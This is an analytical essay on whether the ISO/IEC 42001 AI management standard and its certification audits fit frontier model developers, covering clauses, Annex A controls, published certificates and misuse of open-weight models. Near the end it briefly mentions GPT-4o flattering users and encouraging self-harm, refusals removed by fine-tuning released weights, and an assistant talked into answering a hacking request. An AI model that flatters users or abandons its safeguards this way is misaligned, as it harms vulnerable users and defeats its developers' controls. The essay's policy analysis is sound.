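# Whether ISO/IEC 42001 fits developers of frontier and general-purpose AI models

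## What are ISO/IEC 42001 and a frontier model developer?

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work with artificial intelligence (AI). Two non-governmental bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published it in December 2023. It is 51 pages long, and ISO sells it for 225 Swiss francs. ISO (2023) describes it as the world's first standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. Organisations of any size that develop, sell or use AI can adopt the standard, and they can hire an outside firm to audit them and issue a certificate. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable AI models, now hold such certificates, as Anda Bologa reported for the Center for European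 Policy Analysis (CEPA) in the summer of 2026. Whether the standard suits companies like these is open to argument, and much of the argument depends on the standard's wording.

### Management standards and product standards

Most standards that shoppers rely on apply to products. To test a bicycle helmet under the European standard EN 1078, a laboratory straps it to a metal headform and drops it onto an anvil. The helmet passes if the headform's deceleration does not exceed 250 times gravity. Anyone with the same equipment can repeat the test.

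A management-system standard applies to an organisation rather than to its products. BSI's *How management system standards can help your business* defines a management system as the way an organisation arranges its processes to achieve its objectives. (BSI is the British standards body, and it also sells certification.) A familiar example is ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. A helmet factory certified to ISO 9001 has shown an auditor that it finds out what its customers require, checks its output and looks for the cause when a batch goes wrong. The auditor does not test the helmets, and ISO 9001 sets no limit on deceleration in an impact. The factory takes that limit from EN 1078 or a customer's contract, and the certificate covers how the factory works to meet it.

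ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001. ISO describes it as a way of managing risks and opportunities across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". It sets no maximum error rate, requires no specific test and forbids no capability.

Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001 because it contains requirements. According to ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* (MSS means management-system standard), a Type A standard contains requirements, a Type B standard contains only guidance, and an auditor can certify an organisation only against requirements. ISO lists 42001 as Type A. An organisation may audit itself, or a customer may audit it, but only an independent third party can issue a certificate. Private certification bodies do these audits; ISO does not.

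ISO also gives most of its management standards the same structure, with identical clause numbers and titles and much of the same text. A company that already runs ISO 9001 or the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 can therefore run one combined system. Because of this shared text, long stretches of ISO/IEC 42001 have little to do with AI in particular. The clauses on leadership, audit and correction would still make sense if "AI" were replaced with "quality".

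### Clauses 4 to 10 as a cycle

The standard's requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. They follow a method ISO describes as Plan-Do-Check-Act, a loop in which an organisation plans, carries out the plan, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. India adopted the international text without deviations as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and the description below uses that wording. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants can serve as an example.

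Under clause 4, the firm works out its context. It considers the intended purpose of its software, decides what role it plays (developer, provider, user or several of these) and identifies the interested parties (applicants, employers and regulators). It chooses which of their requirements the management system will address. It then defines and documents the system's scope, which may cover only part of a larger company. Climate change is the only hazard clause 4 names explicitly, and the firm must determine whether it is a relevant issue. ISO has been adding climate wording to its management standards generally.

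Clause 5 covers leadership. Top management issues an AI policy, provides the resources and assigns responsibility for running the system and reporting on it.

Clause 6, on planning, matters most. The firm sets its own risk criteria, which separate acceptable from unacceptable risk. It identifies risks that bear on its AI objectives, estimates their consequences for itself, individuals and societies, judges their likelihood where it can, and compares the results with the criteria. It also conducts a separate impact assessment of how the software's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies, and it must consider the findings in the risk assessment. The impact assessment matters because the risk assessment starts from the firm's own objectives, so a firm that thought only of its sales could otherwise overlook the effects on the applicants.

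If the firm discovers that its software ranks women lower for engineering jobs, it has to choose how to treat the risk, pick controls to carry out that treatment, and get a designated manager to approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk. A note to that definition says that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect.

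Clause 7 covers support, meaning competent staff, communication and records. Under clause 8, the firm carries out the plan and repeats its risk and impact assessments at intervals it sets, or when significant changes arise.

Clause 9 requires the firm to check its management system. The firm decides what to measure and how. Its internal auditors examine whether the system conforms to the standard and to the firm's own rules, and whether people follow it. Top management then reviews the system at planned intervals.

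Clause 10 requires a firm that finds a nonconformity to deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check whether the same fault exists elsewhere, and later review whether the remedy worked. A nonconformity is a failure to fulfil a requirement, which is not the same as a harm. In the case of the job applicants, the bias would count because discrimination law sets an external requirement. Where neither the law nor a customer has set one, requirements come mostly from the firm's own policy and criteria, though the definition of a requirement also includes expectations implied by custom or common practice.

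### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A of the standard is a reference list to help organisations choose controls. It contains 38 controls in nine groups, covering policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of an AI system, data, information for outsiders, use, and relations with third parties. The life cycle group is the largest, with nine controls. The 38 include a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role, a record of where data came from, and a plan for telling users about incidents. Most of the controls require the organisation to define, document or establish something, but let it decide the content. The control on verification and validation is typical. Under it, the organisation must define and document its measures for checking the system and specify criteria for using them, but it chooses the measures and criteria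 itself.

The controls in Annex A are optional and serve as a checklist. An organisation first determines which controls its risks require, then compares them with Annex A to verify that it has omitted nothing necessary. It must also identify any controls it needs that the annex lacks. Annex B gives advice on how to carry out each control, and an organisation may depart from that advice without giving reasons.

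The organisation must justify its choice of controls in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it has found necessary and gives a reason for each inclusion and exclusion. It may exclude a control because its risk assessment showed no need for it, or because no outside rule demands it. The firm with the ranking software might exclude the control on suppliers if it builds everything itself, and add a control that is not in Annex A, such as a quarterly comparison of the scores that men and women receive. A Statement of Applicability can therefore be much stricter or much thinner than the annex and still conform to the standard.

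### Dates, and whether a revision is coming

Planning for ISO/IEC 42001 began before the current generation of AI products. SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology (JTC 1), set up an advisory group on a management standard in October 2019, approved a study of the case for one in April 2020 and approved the project that October (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) dates the draft stage to 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023). The subcommittee may have used the year between ChatGPT's release and publication to respond, but it designed the standard when most AI products did one job.

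CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved ISO/IEC 42001 without modification on 13 March 2026, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), and the national standards bodies had until September 2026 to adopt it. This does not make it a route to compliance with the EU's AI Act. For that purpose, the European standards bodies published a different document in July 2026, on quality management at providers of high-risk AI systems. CEPA's article explains that companies that follow this second document will be presumed to comply with the law once the European Commission formally recognises it. The two documents overlap, but a company cannot use one in place of the other.

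No revision or amendment of ISO/IEC 42001 seems to be under way. In June 2026 ISO still listed the first edition and showed nothing under development to amend or replace it, while it marked ISO 9001 and dozens of other management standards as under revision. The closest thing to a plan is in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), where the working group in charge includes "assessment of possible revision of existing body of work" on its 36-month horizon, which would run to 2028.

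New work is instead taking place in related projects. SC 42's new projects include guidance on implementing 42001, risks in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and AI incident reporting. In April 2026 Singapore proposed a separate standard for testing generative AI (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). Another SC 42 group has tentatively scheduled a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence) for more than five years from now.

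ISO/IEC 42001 takes its terms from another standard, ISO/IEC 22989, whose vocabulary is also changing. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Chair Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (2024) mentions work to add generative AI to the committee's terminology. Work on a second amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 began in October 2025, according to the date in *Information technology*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards institute. But ISO/IEC 42001 cites the 2022 edition, and its rules state that a dated reference covers only the edition cited. On a strict reading, new terms would not enter ISO/IEC 42001 until that standard was itself changed.

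### What sets a frontier developer apart

A general-purpose model is one that can do many tasks and that people can build into many systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest current capability, and it may have capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models.

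The firm with the ranking software knows what its product is for before writing any code. Clause 6 suits it well, since it requires an organisation to determine its risks according to an AI system's domain, application context and intended use. A frontier developer has one model that drafts contracts, repairs software and answers questions about medicines, often inside other companies' products. A note to the clause allows an organisation to treat several AI systems as a group, but it does not cover a single system with no particular domain.

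The order of work also differs. Annex A follows the usual engineering sequence of specifying what the system should do, documenting the design and then verifying the result. Frontier developers do set targets, but they cannot list in advance everything a model will be able to do, and they learn much of it by testing the model once it exists. These tests are called model evaluations, and they are unrelated to the "risk evaluation" of clause 6, in which an organisation compares a risk with its criteria. The standard's introduction lists three features of AI that can need special management: opaque automatic decisions, behaviour that comes from data instead of hand-written logic, and systems that keep learning during use. None of the three describes very well a finished model whose developers are still discovering its abilities, although the second comes close.

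Unlike the ranking firm, which sells to employers it can name and bind by contract, a frontier developer serves millions of people it has never met, some of whom want to do harm. If the developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run and modify the model, it may not even learn who the users are.

ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations "providing or using products or services that utilize AI systems". A frontier model may be dangerous before it becomes part of a product, while it is still in training or only the company's own staff have access to it. Someone could steal a copy, or the model could act in ways its developers did not intend. The standard does not exclude these cases, because clause 4 also mentions systems that an organisation develops, but it is written largely with products and customers in mind.

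Several frontier developers have published their own policies for these risks, known as frontier safety frameworks. Each sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. These policies typically include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. They are structured more like the helmet test than ISO 9001, because they have a limit, a measurement and a consequence. The big difference is that the developer writes the limit itself, often in words where the helmet standard has a number.

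### The dispute over what the text leaves out

The complaint against using ISO/IEC 42001 at frontier developers is that it omits the controls that matter most for preventing the worst harms. None of its 38 controls covers testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting trained parameters from theft, or deciding when to stop training. Bologa similarly writes that the certificate confirms that a company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks, but does not guarantee that people cannot misuse Anthropic's Claude. She is writing about reassuring corporate customers and does not discuss catastrophic risks, but the gap between having a process and having a safe model is wider where the possible harm is greater.

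Defenders can reply that the omission is deliberate. The drafters state in the introduction that they avoid specific guidance on management processes, and they invite organisations to use other frameworks as well. They define risk broadly enough to cover any sector's hazards. Once a developer has identified help with biological weapons as a risk, it must assess that risk, determine the controls that its chosen treatment needs, including those missing from Annex A, record them, check that they work and correct them if they fail. It must also consider individuals and societies, not only its own losses. Omitting a list of dangers has an advantage too, since a list fixed in 2023 would look dated by now and the committee has no date for a second edition.

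Both sides describe the text correctly, I think it is fair to say of neither that it has misread a clause. 

They disagree because everything the defenders describe begins only after the developer has identified the risk and judged it unacceptable. Two developers whose models give the same help to a would-be poisoner could both complete the steps of clause 6 and reach opposite decisions. One might set strict criteria and withhold its model, while the other might rate the danger as unlikely, accept it, have the designated manager approve the decision, and release its model.

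An auditor who wanted to object to the second developer could best rely on that clause's requirement for a process whose repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". Consistency and comparability are of little use here because they concern one organisation's assessments over time, not comparisons with its competitors. The auditor could argue that a risk assessment without any serious test of the model is not valid, but the clause gives no criterion for validity, so the auditor would have to bring one from elsewhere.

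## What does a frontier developer's certificate say?

Two other standards govern the auditors' work, and they might supply the criterion for serious model testing that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. ISO/IEC 17021-1, from 2015, sets out how certification bodies should audit and certify management systems of every kind. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) supplements it for AI management systems only. Most of the wording of both is public, because India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) copied it into a checklist for applicants, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). An accreditation board decides whether a certification body is competent, and a body that passes can call its certificates accredited.

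### From scope to certificate

A developer proposes the scope of its own audit when it applies to a certification body. The application also describes its sites and processes and names any consultant who helped build its management system. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system" and that the Statement of Applicability reflects this. That should stop a developer from certifying only its help desk and leaving out the more difficult processes. But which processes are significant depends on the AI system the developer puts forward, and a company that puts forward a chat service built on another company's model has far fewer of them than the company that trained the model.

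Before the audit, the certification body asks whether the client considers any relevant information too sensitive to show. ISO/IEC 42006 gives source code and raw data as examples. If the body thinks it can audit the system adequately without the material, it goes ahead. If not, it must tell the client that the audit can't start until they agree on access. This judgement could matter a good deal for a frontier developer, because its code and training data are among its most valuable secrets. Outsiders do not learn how the body reached its judgement.

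Stage 1 of the audit is mainly a document review. The auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessment and the other documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and judge whether the client is ready for stage 2. The certification body LRQA says in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* that this visit usually takes two days and includes a review with top management. The auditors must also point out any problem that could count as a nonconformity at stage 2, and the certification body must consider how long the client needs to fix it before the auditors return.

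At stage 2 the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. ISO/IEC 42006 defines the purpose as evaluating how effectively the client has implemented the system and confirming that it "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records, but they check only a sample. Suppose a developer's procedure requires a review board to approve every model release. An auditor might choose two releases from the past year, ask for the minutes, and ask a board member what she looked at before she voted. At the closing meeting the auditors must warn the client that sampling leaves some uncertainty, and their report must include a disclaimer about it.

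The auditors recommend whether to certify, and someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides. Before certifying, the body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity, but it need only accept the client's plan for correcting a minor one. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter surveillance audits during that time.

### What auditors must know, and whether they test the model

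ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, requires each auditor to have an education equivalent to university level, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and some experience of auditing management systems. The team leader must meet further requirements, including experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, though three information-security audits can substitute for these until the end of 2027.

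Every auditor must understand basic AI concepts and the life cycle of an AI system. The team as a whole must know about risk and impact assessment, data quality, bias, software development, machine learning and the law that applies to AI. It must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. Such a team would be quite good at auditing the firm whose software ranks job applicants, but the required subjects don't include biological weapons, offensive hacking or the design of tests for dangerous capabilities.

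The certification body can fill that gap if it chooses. It has to set its own competence criteria for each client's technical area, and ISO/IEC 42006 lists computer vision, language processing, fraud detection and healthcare only as examples. It can also bring in technical experts, who may advise the auditors but not act as auditors. A conscientious certification body could therefore send a biosecurity specialist to a frontier developer, while another could decide that "natural language processing" describes the client well enough.

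The clauses that NABCB reproduces from the two standards do not require an auditor to test a model. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires an audit to include interviews, observation and a review of records. It also allows other methods, so an auditor may test a model if the client agrees. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO/IEC (2025) put to a vote between February and April of that year, has three annexes, which cover audit time, worked examples of audit time, and a template for the certificate.

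Auditors can look at the records of the developer's own model evaluations. If the developer's procedure calls for a test of biological knowledge before each release, auditors can ask for the results, the date and the name of the person who accepted them. They might discover that nobody ran the test, a serious finding that outsiders could hardly make, but they are much less likely to discover that the test was too easy. Even an auditor who knew of a harder test could not recommend it, because ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certification bodies from recommending specific solutions concerning a client's AI systems. The ban is sensible because it prevents auditors from later certifying their own advice.

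The case for the audit is stronger than this may suggest. Under ISO/IEC 42006, every audit must aim to determine whether the management system is effective and whether the client has achieved the objectives it set for that system. A developer might set the objective that its models give no meaningful help to somebody building a weapon. An auditor who took the clause seriously would then want evidence about the models, not just meeting minutes. However, the developer chooses the objective and produces the evidence. If the objective is merely to complete a safety review before every launch, the developer achieves it whatever the reviewers find.

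OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models, would evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. A certification body may read what such evaluators write, but neither auditing standard requires their work for certification.

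### What a certificate contains

A complete certificate is easier to find for an ordinary software company than for a frontier developer. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work, is fairly typical of what the rules require. The two-page certificate gives the date of the decision, the expiry date three years later, the company's address in San Jose, and the version of the Statement of Applicability (1.2, from June 2025). Its scope covers all the company's AI-based automation products, including features that run on outside suppliers' models, and the departments that build and support them. It lists the company's roles as "AI Provider and AI User".

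At the foot of the page, A-LIGN states that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified, whether inside or outside its scope. The scope is made up largely of products, but they are named to show which part of the company's work the auditors examined. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a similar statement on every certificate, saying that the holder may not label products, processes or services on the basis of the certificate.

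A reader of such a certificate can reasonably conclude that the company had an AI management system on the date given and that auditors examined a sample of it. The reader can also conclude that what the auditors saw conformed to ISO/IEC 42001 within the stated scope, or that the company had corrected or planned to correct what did not. If the certificate is accredited, an accreditation body has also checked the certification body. The certificate does not show that any model is safe, that the auditors tried one, or that the company obeys the law. A note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a certification audit is not an audit of legal compliance.

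ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to prohibit clients, by contract, from making misleading statements about a certificate, implying that it covers a product, or claiming that it covers activities outside its scope. If a client breaks these rules, the certification body must respond, with measures ranging from requesting a correction to withdrawing the certificate.

### Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 and called itself one of the first frontier developers to hold one. Schellman Compliance, an American certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued it. Voting on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 closed that April, so Schellman's first audit of Anthropic came before its special requirements for AI auditors were in force. Later audits may well have followed them.

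Anthropic describes the certificate as independent validation that it has "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". Apart from the word "comprehensive", this is close to what a certificate can support. Anthropic goes further when it lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's key elements, which a reader could easily take to mean that Schellman had verified how Claude behaves. Under the standard's control on verification, Schellman could check that Anthropic had defined its own tests and followed them, but "rigorous" is Anthropic's own description of the testing. Anthropic also hopes the certificate will assure the public of its commitment to AI safety, which is more than a certificate about management can easily do.

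The announcement does not give the certificate's scope. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the developer interface, and directs people with consumer accounts to another page. This does not establish that the certificate covers only the commercial side, because an article about commercial products would list a company-wide certificate too. The public entry in Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), dated 21 October 2025, describes the standard in general terms and gives no scope either. The exact wording of the certificate, which Anthropic said it had put in its online Trust Center, would help to decide how far the management system extends into training and research.

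### OpenAI

OpenAI makes a broader claim but publishes less to support it. The company says in *Security & privacy* that it maintains an ISO/IEC 42001 management system covering its "consumer and business AI products and models", in the roles of AI producer and AI provider. Roughly, a producer develops AI and a provider supplies it to others. The word "models" suggests that the system covers the models themselves as well as the services built on them. If the certificate uses the same wording, its scope is one of the most ambitious that any developer has claimed.

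OpenAI's wording is slightly odd, though. It writes on the same page that it maintains "certifications" for information security and privacy, but for AI it writes that it maintains a management system, which any organisation may say without an outside audit. The claim to be certified for AI appears only on a badge that reads "ISO 42001 Certified".

Two other OpenAI pages do not clear this up. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July 2026, is a matrix of the business and government products that each audit covers. It has columns for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701, the standards for information security and privacy, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 27001 is also a management-system standard, which applies to an organisation and not to products, so that distinction does not explain the omission. The matrix may be older than the certificate. OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where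 customers go for compliance documents, also lists the company's security and privacy certificates and omits ISO/IEC 42001.

None of the three pages gives the certificate, its date or the name of the certification body. The certificate very probably exists, because CEPA counts OpenAI among the certified companies and a company of OpenAI's size would be reckless to display a false badge. But the most interesting word in OpenAI's claim is "models", and readers cannot yet check that word on OpenAI's website against an auditor's wording.

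### IBM

IBM's certificate covers the management system behind Granite, a family of general-purpose language models that IBM publishes for anyone to download. The models are not at the frontier. Schellman did the audit. Gauthier and Leist write in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the process took less than three months and ended with no nonconformities, and that IBM's processes "meet the highest levels of scrutiny".

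Neither figure is as impressive as it sounds. IBM does not say how many days of auditing took place during the three months. A clean result is partly a product of the procedure, because the auditors warn the client about likely nonconformities at stage 1 and the client can fix them before stage 2. It also depends on what the company has promised to do, since modest rules are easier to keep.

Some IBM employees describe the certificate more carefully than others. Gauthier and Leist correctly say that it is for the management system. In the same article, David Cox, IBM's vice president for AI models, speaks of earning certification "for our flagship Granite models" and calls Granite the first open model family "to meet that bar", but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no bar for model families. Schellman would have to judge whether his remark breaks the rule against implying that a product is certified. Its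 chief executive is quoted a paragraph later saying that her team is proud to be IBM's partner. The quotation does not violate any clause on impartiality, but it is uncomfortable for a firm that has to police IBM's advertising.

Gauthier and Leist also write that IBM stress-tests Granite against real-world threats "beyond certification requirements". IBM may do these tests very well, but by its own account the certificate does not depend on them.

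### Microsoft, and other companies' models

Microsoft names services. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* limits the certificate it describes to Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, the assistants in its office software. By May 2026 it had added Copilot Studio, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* (2026) reported, and a second yearly audit had again produced no nonconformities. (The article calls this a recertification. In the usual three-year cycle, the audit a year after the first would be a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole system.)

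The default model in Copilot at that time was OpenAI's GPT-5, and customers could choose Anthropic's Claude instead. Both models therefore run inside a certified service whose owner, Microsoft, did not train them. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft reviews outside model suppliers for security and privacy before adding their models. Microsoft's auditors can check that these reviews took place. The training itself falls under OpenAI's and Anthropic's own management systems.

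Microsoft has another certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models, a cloud service that includes OpenAI's models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. A customer who hears that GPT-5 is "covered by ISO 42001" would therefore need to ask whether the certificate belongs to the company that made the model or to one that resells it, because the two have very different opportunities to prevent harm.

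Large companies can also hold separate certificates for different parts of their business. Oracle announced separate certificates from Schellman for its cloud AI, health and life-sciences services. Public claims about Amazon and Google are vaguer. CEPA writes that the certificates of their cloud businesses, AWS and Google Cloud, apply to parts of their AI operations, but it doesn't list the parts. It is therefore unclear whether Google's certificate covers any of the training of Gemini, its frontier model.

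### What stays unpublished

The certificate is shorter than both the Statement of Applicability and the audit report, which contains the findings and the evidence for them. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certification body owns the report and gives it to the client. It must keep nearly everything else it learns confidential unless the client has made it public. The certificate must state which version of the Statement of Applicability the audit used, such as version 1.2, but a reader cannot learn from this what the statement contains.

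The missing statement would show whether a frontier developer had added its own controls for dangerous capabilities or the theft of trained parameters, and so whether the auditors had any reason to look at these subjects. Some companies release more than they must. Microsoft says its audit report is available alongside the certificate on its Service Trust Portal. OpenAI's portal lists a document called "ISO SoA", the usual abbreviation for a Statement of Applicability, but does not identify the standard. The document is more likely to concern information security than AI, because ISO/IEC 27001 also requires such a statement and the portal's announcements are about that standard.

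ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid, which standard it covers and what its scope is, except in rare cases where the client has requested secrecy, for instance for security reasons. Anyone can therefore ask Schellman about Anthropic's or IBM's certificate. To ask about OpenAI's, they would first have to find out which certification body issued it.

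## Can rules about intended use cover misuse by others and released weights?

Outsiders can learn what a certified developer must do about people who use its models to do harm from the wording of ISO/IEC 42001, even without seeing the developer's Statement of Applicability. Much of that wording depends on an AI system's intended use, which is the use the developer designs and documents it for.

### Where misuse appears in the clauses

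Clause 4.1 starts from a system's intended purpose, and clause 6.1.1 ties the risks to the system's domain, application context and intended use. Clause 6.1.1 also mentions the organisation's external and internal context. A developer that wanted to consider criminals at this stage would have to do so under "external context". The notes to clause 4.1 in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition list laws, regulators, incentives, culture and competitors as examples of external context. The list does not include criminals, but it is open-ended, so a developer may add them.

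The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 covers a system's foreseeable misuse as well as its intended use. The standard's list of definitions includes neither term. In ordinary language, foreseeable misuse is use that a developer does not intend but can reasonably expect. The word "misuse" appears nowhere else in clauses 4 to 10 and in none of the 38 controls.

Having identified the misuse, the organisation must "consider" the results of its impact assessment in its risk assessment. This is weaker than other requirements in clause 6, under which an organisation must compare its risks with its criteria and obtain a manager's approval for the risks it keeps. If a developer's impact assessment concludes that criminals will use its model to write malicious software, the developer has to show an auditor that its risk assessors took this into account, but not that the finding changed anything.

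Annex B has more to offer, though only as advice. An organisation should analyse "how actors can misuse AI systems", according to the guidance on societal impacts. The examples there are faked videos, interference in elections and unfair denial of loans. Attacks on computer networks and help with weapons are missing, though "national security" does appear in a bracketed list of effects on government. (The EU's rules for general-purpose models name categories of misuse that developers must examine.)

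ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), a companion standard with an annex on using it alongside ISO/IEC 42001, covers misuse only briefly. Its subsection on benefits and harms runs to about three pages, but the next one covers both system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse on a single page (p. 19). That leaves little room for the many ways a general-purpose model can be misused.

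### Whose use the controls govern

Control A.9.4 appears to cover misuse by others, because it requires an organisation to ensure "that the AI system is used according to the intended uses". Read alone, this would oblige OpenAI to ensure that nobody ever uses ChatGPT for fraud, which no company could promise.

The surrounding text supports a narrower reading. The stated objective of the A.9 group is that "the organization uses AI systems responsibly". The guidance calls for deploying the system according to its instructions, keeping logs that can demonstrate this, and raising any concerns with the system's supplier. This is sensible advice for a hospital that has bought software for reading scans. It also applies to a frontier developer whose own staff use its models, but it has little bearing on what people outside the company do with them.

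The controls in group A.8 extend to outsiders, but they work by giving and receiving information. The developer should tell users what the system is for and how it could cause harm, and may take foreseeable misuse into account when deciding what to tell them. It must also give people a way to report adverse impacts. A warning that a model makes mistakes about medicines will lead a careful user to check the dose with a pharmacist, but information is unlikely to deter someone planning a fraud, who already knows that the developer disapproves.

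Group A.10, on suppliers and customers, has a similar limit. Annex B suggests that an organisation can treat a risk by informing its customer, "so that the customer can then treat the corresponding risks". This can work between two companies with a contract, provided the customer also wants to reduce the risk. Annex B also mentions usage agreements, but as a way to learn what customers expect, whereas frontier developers use them largely to forbid certain uses.

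The guidance comes closest to addressing misuse by customers in one sentence about monitoring. It says that when people use a system for purposes it was not designed for, or in ways nobody anticipated, the organisation should consider whether those uses are appropriate, but it does not recommend stopping them.

### A parcel company's assistant and the model beneath it

Suppose a parcel company puts a chat assistant on its website. The assistant tells customers where their parcels are and lets them change the delivery day. The company built it on a general-purpose model rented from a frontier developer, and both companies hold certificates.

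The parcel company can apply the clauses easily. The assistant's purpose is tracking and rebooking, its domain is parcel delivery, and its context is a public website. The main risks that follow are that the assistant might give someone the wrong delivery day or reveal an address. Under clause 6.1.4, the company also considers misuse. A thief might pose as a neighbour and redirect a parcel, or a student might use the assistant to write an essay for free. The company can roughly estimate the cost of both, because the assistant can access only delivery records and the company has last year's fraud figures. It adds a control requiring an order number. It also tests the assistant on past customer conversations, in line with Annex B's advice to consider how well test data represent the intended domain of use.

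If a stranger asks the parcel company's assistant for help breaking into a corporate network, the assistant should refuse because the request has nothing to do with parcels. The company loses no business by refusing, and it can apply this intended-use rule without knowing who the stranger is or how dangerous a good answer would be.

The stranger then sends the same request to the frontier developer's own chat service. The developer might have recorded the intended purpose as helping people with many kinds of lawful tasks. Clause 4.1 does not require a narrow purpose, so an auditor would probably accept this one, but it rules out very little. Domain and application context also rule out little, since the model has users in almost every domain.

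Another difficulty is that security testing is lawful. Companies pay people to attack their networks and find weak points, and these testers ask a model for the same help as a thief would, often in the same words. A hired tester's request falls within the intended use, but the same request from a thief does not. The developer could allow help only with attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. That would define the thief's request as misuse, but it wouldn't help anyone recognise it.

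Clause 6.1.4 clearly covers cyberattacks, which are a foreseeable misuse of any model that writes software well, and a developer that left them out would have trouble with a competent auditor. But the clause also requires the developer to determine the consequences, and the parcel company's methods don't work for that. The harm depends on how much the model adds to what the stranger could do alone. A new model has no equivalent of last year's fraud figures, so the developer has to test it on attacks.

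The guidance could lead the developer to test only ordinary use or to test for attacks as well. Test data that represent the intended domain of use will give the developer a good test of ordinary programming. Annex B also suggests a plan for evaluating the whole system for risks to individuals and societies. Attack tests would fit such a plan, but so would a short discussion among the staff.

Treating the risk is also harder. The parcel company could refuse every off-topic request, but a developer that refused every question about security would fail its honest customers. It could instead, for example, refuse only the most dangerous requests, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, or check the credentials of people who want advanced help. The clauses require the developer to choose a treatment and record the choice, but let it decide where to draw the line.

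The standard works better if the stranger returns to the parcel company and talks its assistant into answering. The controls in A.10 require each company to allocate responsibilities in advance. Under Annex B, the parcel company should also require its supplier to correct a model that does not perform as intended. The two companies know each other and can enforce a contract between them, but neither has a contract of any value with the stranger.

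### After others hold the weights

In the example, the frontier developer runs the model on its own computers, where it can watch the stranger's account and close it. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that option by publishing the weights, or trained parameters, because the stranger can then run the model at home. Meta's Muse Glimmer, from August 2026, is a recent case. It has 30 billion parameters, and Meta compressed it to fit into less than 20 gigabytes of memory on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026).

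*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that once a model's weights are released, users can switch off any filter that sits outside the model. They can also remove its tendency to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Nobody can monitor all the copies or recall them.

Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues do not conclude that developers should keep all weights secret, because open models let independent researchers study systems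 close to the frontier and prevent a few companies from holding all the power.

Several of the standard's controls depend on access that the developer no longer has once it releases a model's weights. Control A.6.2.6 requires it to define the elements of ongoing operation, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The developer can publish a better version, but a criminal who prefers the old one can keep using it. Control A.6.2.8 requires event logs at least while the system is in use. When the model runs on someone else's computer, that person controls any logs. Control A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users about incidents. The developer can post a notice, but it may not know who the users are or whether they will see it. Annex B suggests ways to deal with failures, such as restoring an earlier version or turning features off, but the developer can't apply them to copies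 that other people hold.

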